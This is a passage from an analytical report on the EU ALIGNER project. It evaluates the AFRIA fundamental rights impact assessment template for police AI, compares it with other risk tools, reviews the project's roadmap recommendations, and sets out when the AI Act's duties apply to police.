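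Casaburo and Marsh say that AP4AI is not practical enough to serve as a rights assessment. They cite the 2022 blueprint, and the self-assessment tool partly addresses their criticism. The two instruments also differ in purpose, since AP4AI is about whether a force can answer for its use of AI, while AFRIA is about which rights a particular system could harm.

The other alternative is a toolkit from INTERPOL, the international police organisation, and UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice. Its five principles are lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance (UNICRI, 2023). INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) turns the first four into 24 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about how likely a problem is and the other about how serious it would be. Police answer both from 1 to 5 and multiply the answers.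 Scores of 1 to 3 are low, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme.

The questionnaire is better than AFRIA in two respects. INTERPOL and UNICRI define serious harm partly by how hard it is to recover from, which gives officers something concrete to judge. They also tell police to bring every risk down to low, and to consider redesigning or abandoning a system whose risk is extreme. Bringing every risk down to low is stricter than it looks, because a "severe" harm scores 4 and so is a medium risk even when it is very unlikely (4 × 1 = 4). Police can only bring it down to low by making the harm less severe or removing its source.

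Multiplication also has the odd result that a very unlikely catastrophe scores 5, the same as a very likely but trivial inconvenience. AFRIA's grid doesn't use multiplication, so its designers were free to treat these two cases differently.

Casaburo and Marsh object that the questionnaire does not cover every risk to fundamental rights and gives too little guidance on what to do when risks materialise. The first point is correct, but INTERPOL and UNICRI never intended the questionnaire to replace a human rights assessment, which they tell police to carry out separately. The second problem is similar to AFRIA's weakness at (f). A European force could sensibly use AFRIA to assess the effects on fundamental rights and borrow the questionnaire's definitions of harm and its rule about acceptable risk.

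### Is AFRIA still the only one?

In their 2024 final report on CORDIS, the partners called AFRIA the "first (and, currently, only)" template for assessing the fundamental rights impact of police AI. General methods already existed. *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments* offers a four-phase framework, and Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sets out the key elements of a model template. Neither contradicts the partners' claim, which was about police AI.

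More guides have appeared since:

- ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* covers Article 27 in five phases and comes with a questionnaire. Its authors wrote it for public authorities in general.
- FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, covers how to assess high-risk systems and reduce their risks. Law enforcement is one of its main subjects, according to eucrim's *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary from 2026.
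- The Strategic Group on Technology and Ethics published a seven-step ethics method for police in 2025. The group warns that its examples have had no legal vetting, so a use that it finds ethical may still be unlawful.
- CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025) is for British forces, which the AI Act does not generally bind.

None of these is a police-specific template for Article 27, so the partners' claim may still be true. But the claim matters less now that a force can combine a detailed general guide with material written for police.

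### Objections

Police fill in AFRIA themselves, so the officers who want a tool may end up judging its risks. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, raised related concerns about FRIAs in general. It asked the Commission to require transparency, effective remedies, and assessors who have expertise in fundamental rights or get help. Self-assessment is defensible because only the force knows exactly how it will use a system, and Article 27 puts the duty on the deployer. Casaburo and Marsh also advise police to consult outside experts, because police decision-makers cannot realistically have all the knowledge needed, but a force can ignore this advice. An independent review of every assessment that still contains a serious or critical risk would be a modest and worthwhile addition.

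The people whom a system affects have no guaranteed say either, under the Act or AFRIA. The Act's recital says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. Civil society representatives commented on AFRIA's design, but a force can't learn from their comments what residents of a particular district think of a particular tool. Police could ask a tenants' association or a youth organisation without revealing anything about a case, even though they fairly object that they can't warn suspects about an investigation. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, an American framework from 2026, includes community representatives in the assessment team.

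AFRIA's four groups of rights also omit some important ones. ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments* explains that a FRIA, unlike a data protection assessment, should cover all fundamental rights. The most surprising omission is the right to liberty, since a false face match can lead to an innocent person being detained. Freedom of assembly and the rights of the child are missing too. Casaburo and Marsh would answer that they chose the rights most likely to be harmed, and a shorter form is more likely to be read carefully. Police can also add their own sections. Gill-Pedro argues that authorities may assess more than Article 27 requires, or decide not to use AI at all, and that AI providers cannot challenge either choice under EU internal market or fundamental rights law. A blank fifth section headed "other rights" would be very easy to add.

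The objection to scoring is more serious, and it applies to AFRIA more than to Article 27, which requires no scores. Scores measure levels of risk, whereas the Charter sets conditions for limiting a right, such as a legal basis and proportionality. If a force has no legal basis for collecting certain data, collecting it is unlawful even if the harm is minor and rare. Searching a murder suspect's phone may be lawful even though it seriously harms the suspect's privacy. *Fundamental rights impact assessment*, a text by the EU's rights agency, makes the general point that nobody can automate compliance with fundamental rights and that each use needs its own examination, though assessors can still work systematically.

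AFRIA partly meets this objection because police have to write down their reasoning as well as a rating, and a court or supervisor would need that reasoning. The ratings help police decide which problem to deal with first, but a police chief who looks only at the final column could assume that "low risk" means lawful.

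## The roadmap's recommendations and what became of them

The partners compiled all their results, including AFRIA, in the policy and research roadmap, which they planned to publish in September 2022 and then update every six months. The deliverables on CORDIS include four updates, the last of them due in September 2024, when the project ended. Lückerath, Wischott and colleagues (2023) published the second version, *ALIGNER D5.5 Research Roadmap for AI in Support of Law Enforcement*, in July 2023, about four months late.

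Each version of the roadmap combined what the partners had learned so far from the workshops, the technology assessments and the legal work. The second version had six authors, and the last, *ALIGNER D5.8 Final Update of the Research Roadmap for AI* (Lückerath, Wischott and colleagues, 2024), had eight. The two new authors, Jarlsbo and Norea Normelli, also co-wrote the book chapter on how ALIGNER assessed technologies.

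The partners wrote the roadmap for police, policymakers, funding agencies and researchers. They included funding agencies because the Commission wanted advice on what to pay for next. A separate policy document, with two yearly updates, was meant to set out the social and ethical advantages and disadvantages of police AI so that the roadmap could reflect them.

### The recommendations and research needs

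The final roadmap contains nine policy recommendations and 19 areas that need more research, according to CORDIS, which gives one example of each. The partners say the policy recommendations have a "specific focus" on the AI Act and law enforcement. One of their workshops covered recommendations for making police use of AI acceptable to society, so the discussion focused more on how police should use AI than on whether they should.

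One policy recommendation was specific **officer training** to make officers more aware of the risks in AI systems. popAI's participants also recommended training, according to ECAS. CEPOL already exists to provide it. The recommendation is sensible, but awareness may not be enough. Research cited by Casaburo and Marsh suggests that officers overrule AI mainly when its results conflict with their stereotypes, and a lecture on bias might not change that habit. Officers would probably learn more from practising on old cases in which the software was wrong, and their force could then measure how many errors they caught.

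**The effect of AI on the fairness and transparency of judicial decisions** is the example of a research need. Police AI can influence a trial even if the judge never uses AI. For example, police might report that software matched a defendant's face to a video with "94% confidence" (an invented figure). A judge could easily take this to mean a 94% chance that the defendant is the person in the video, but that chance also depends on how many people the software searched and how many of them look alike. The defence may have no way to find this out. Researchers could test the effect by giving judges case files that differ only in whether they include the software's result, and comparing their decisions.

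Lückerath told CORDIS that AI "cannot and will not replace human decision-making" but is an important tool to support it. That fairly describes the law's aim, but a tool that supports a decision can also change it. Nobody knows how often that happens in European courts, which is a good reason to have this item on the list.

After the project ended, Lückerath, Casaburo and Ullrich (2025) also discussed the research needs in a seven-page article, *The AI Act in a Law Enforcement Context*, published in June 2025. The Act was final by then, so they could relate the needs to the law as adopted.

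### Advising on an unfinished law

Only the last of the roadmap's five versions was due after the EU had adopted the Act. The earlier ones addressed a text that the European Parliament and the member states were still changing.

Slides from the European Commission's *CERIS Workshop on Artificial Intelligence in Security Research* (2023) give a good idea of the problem. At this event in Brussels in March 2023, a Commission official presented the draft Act to a security audience. Three points in it later changed:

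- **Crime prediction.** The draft classed software that predicts offences by profiling people as high-risk, which would have made it legal under conditions. The final Act bans some of this software.
- **Detecting faked video.** The draft also classed police tools for detecting deepfakes as high-risk. The final list of high-risk uses does not include them.
- **Assessing fundamental rights.** The official's list of duties for users of high-risk AI did not yet include the assessment that Article 27 now requires.

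A police force that followed the draft in 2023 could have prepared paperwork for a prediction tool that it later had to abandon. Waiting for the final law was not a good way for the partners to avoid this risk, because their advice would have come too late to improve the law. They could reduce the risk by stating which draft each recommendation relied on, and they could correct outdated advice in their regular updates.

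Casaburo spoke for ALIGNER at the same workshop, on a panel with the Commission official, a French gendarme, and representatives of AP4AI, the European standards organisations and the CyberPeace Institute. She explained the draft's ban on live face recognition by police in public places, and its limits. European companies could still sell the systems abroad. Police could still search recorded footage, under the high-risk rules. Organisations that scanned crowds for other purposes, such as public health, would be subject only to data protection law. One exception to the ban allowed police to look for suspects in a long list of crimes, from terrorism to product piracy. Casaburo drew on published legal research for these limits, and used a classification of laws that popAI had developed.

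The list of crimes in the final Act is shorter and leaves out product piracy, but there is no evidence that ALIGNER caused this or any other change to the text. Under the heading "Informing the AI Act", CORDIS says that ALIGNER, popAI and STARLIGHT all "serve to support" the Act. The partners report that they summarised their recommendations in policy briefs and gave them to decision-makers at events, but they do not name a provision that changed as a result.

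ALIGNER's work explaining the AI Act to people who would have to apply it is easier to document. Casaburo, Lückerath and Svenmarck presented the roadmap in *H2020 ALIGNER* (2023) at a security research conference in Greece. Casaburo then gave a talk, *Law Enforcement AI and Article 27 of the AI Act* (2024), at a conference of the urban security network Efus, two months before the EU adopted the Act. Most of the influence seems to have run from the law to the project.

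### When the Act applies to police

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties start later. Police originally had until 2 August 2026 to prepare for the high-risk rules. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed those rules. The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July 2026, and the law firm Cooley says it took effect on 27 July.

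| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including those on some crime prediction and most live face recognition by police in public places |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include police uses |
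| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

Article 27 applies to police use of Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The article is in Section 3 of the Act's third chapter, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that Sections 1 to 3 apply to those systems from that day. The Act's 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so some police software could have until then.

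Live face recognition in public places is an exception. Police may use it only in a few situations and must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, according to *Trends in Security Information*, a publication from the Dutch security network Security Delta. They also need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. These conditions are part of the ban in Article 5, which the EU did not postpone, so a force that wants to scan faces at a railway station for a missing child already needs an assessment. It could use AFRIA for this.

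For other high-risk systems, the delay removes for 16 months the legal pressure to use AFRIA. A force that buys software in early 2027 to search recorded footage for faces has no duty under Article 27 to assess it first. Timelex's *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement* points out that data protection, policing and criminal procedure law apply whatever the AI Act's dates. But a force that is short of staff will probably postpone any assessment the law doesn't yet require.

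The delay also gives AFRIA more time to go out of date. By December 2027, the grant will have been over for more than three years. Casaburo has moved from KU Leuven to the University of Luxembourg. Somebody would have to check the templates against the amended Act and any new guidance.

There may also be an official alternative to AFRIA. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a questionnaire template for these assessments, including an automated tool (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025, *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*). Most police forces would prefer a form from the Commission to one from a finished research project. AFRIA would then be most useful as a supplement, because a general questionnaire is unlikely to cover suspects, evidence and fair trials in as much detail.

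### Who has used the results

In their final report on CORDIS, the partners say that "several law enforcement agencies and other research projects" had already taken up the results, using them to assess whether AI technologies complied with the AI Act, both during development and before deployment. The partners don't name any of these agencies or projects. The agencies could include the Basque, Munich and Swedish police, who were partners themselves, and uptake by them would be much weaker evidence than uptake by a force outside the project.

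The Act entered into force only two months before the project ended, and its high-risk duties did not yet apply, so any force that used AFRIA then did so voluntarily. Voluntary use could range from an officer trying out the template on one system to a police chief making it compulsory. The lack of named users doesn't prove that there are none, because police have legitimate reasons not to publish assessments of tools they use in investigations. But a force could say that it uses AFRIA without revealing anything about a case.

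There is better independent evidence that researchers noticed AFRIA. Pandit and Rintamäki, of Dublin City University, call it the "most prominent early work" on fundamental rights impact assessments under the Act. They drew on it and other approaches to work out what information such an assessment needs and how software could help. They did not study whether police who fill in AFRIA make better decisions. ADR Association's *ALIGNER Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment* describes the tool, which is evidence that AFRIA circulated outside the project but not that anyone used it.

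The partners also report that European and international standards bodies took up findings from AFRIA. Elsewhere in the same report, they say that CBRNE Ltd provided "input" to standards work. This is a weaker claim, since a committee may not use the input it receives.

If a harmonised standard adopted an idea from AFRIA, the idea could reach suppliers who have never heard of ALIGNER. Manufacturers have a reason to follow such standards because those who do are presumed to comply with the law, as a representative of the European standards organisations explained at the 2023 workshop. But the presumption concerns the requirements for the AI systems themselves, so a police force would still have to carry out its own assessment under Article 27. The partners do not identify a standard that contains their work.

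Neither the final report nor CORDIS's article on the project mentions Europol, though it would have been an obvious channel to police forces across the EU. In the workshop slides, Europol's Innovation Lab appears only as a contact for AP4AI, an accountability project it helped develop. Someone from Europol may have sat on one of ALIGNER's advisory boards, but the agency has no documented role in producing or spreading the results.

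The final report does not name a follow-up project either. The later articles on research needs and the crime taxonomy continued some of the work, but mainly through people who had been part of ALIGNER.

### What the Commission asked for and what it got

| Request in the call | What ALIGNER delivered |
|---|---|
| Police needs and research gaps | The roadmap, with 19 research areas |
| Recommendations updated at least every six months | Four roadmap updates, and two updates of the separate policy recommendations |
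| Real-life police scenarios, examples and evidence | Scenarios, scenario cards, workshops and a survey |
| Cybersecurity requirements for police AI | A structure for such requirements |
| Ways to prevent criminal misuse of AI | A taxonomy of AI-supported crime and scenarios of criminal use |
| What Europe must set up for testing and evaluation | Methods for assessing technologies, but no separate deliverable on testing |
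| Advice on further work under EU funding programmes | Research recommendations, with funding agencies among the intended readers |

The partners delivered something on nearly every point. Testing is the clearest weakness. The assessment methods help a group judge a technology, but a police force also needs to know how often a face recognition system fails on the force's own footage. Measuring this requires test data, equipment and an independent tester.

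The scenarios only partly meet the Commission's request for real-life scenarios, because several describe possible futures. This was hard to avoid for criminal use of AI, which was still rare when the partners began. For police use, the partners could have followed a few purchases from the first tender to daily operation, which would have given policymakers firmer evidence.

The advice on funding is the hardest to evaluate. The call on CORDIS names Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and the Internal Security Fund as programmes that should benefit. To see whether they did, someone would have to compare the 19 research areas with the topics these programmes later funded, and check whether officials used the roadmap or chose the same topics independently.

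The partners also built AFRIA, a tool for applying the ethical and legal restraints on police AI, though the Commission had asked them only to describe those restraints. AFRIA is the project result that outside researchers have singled out.
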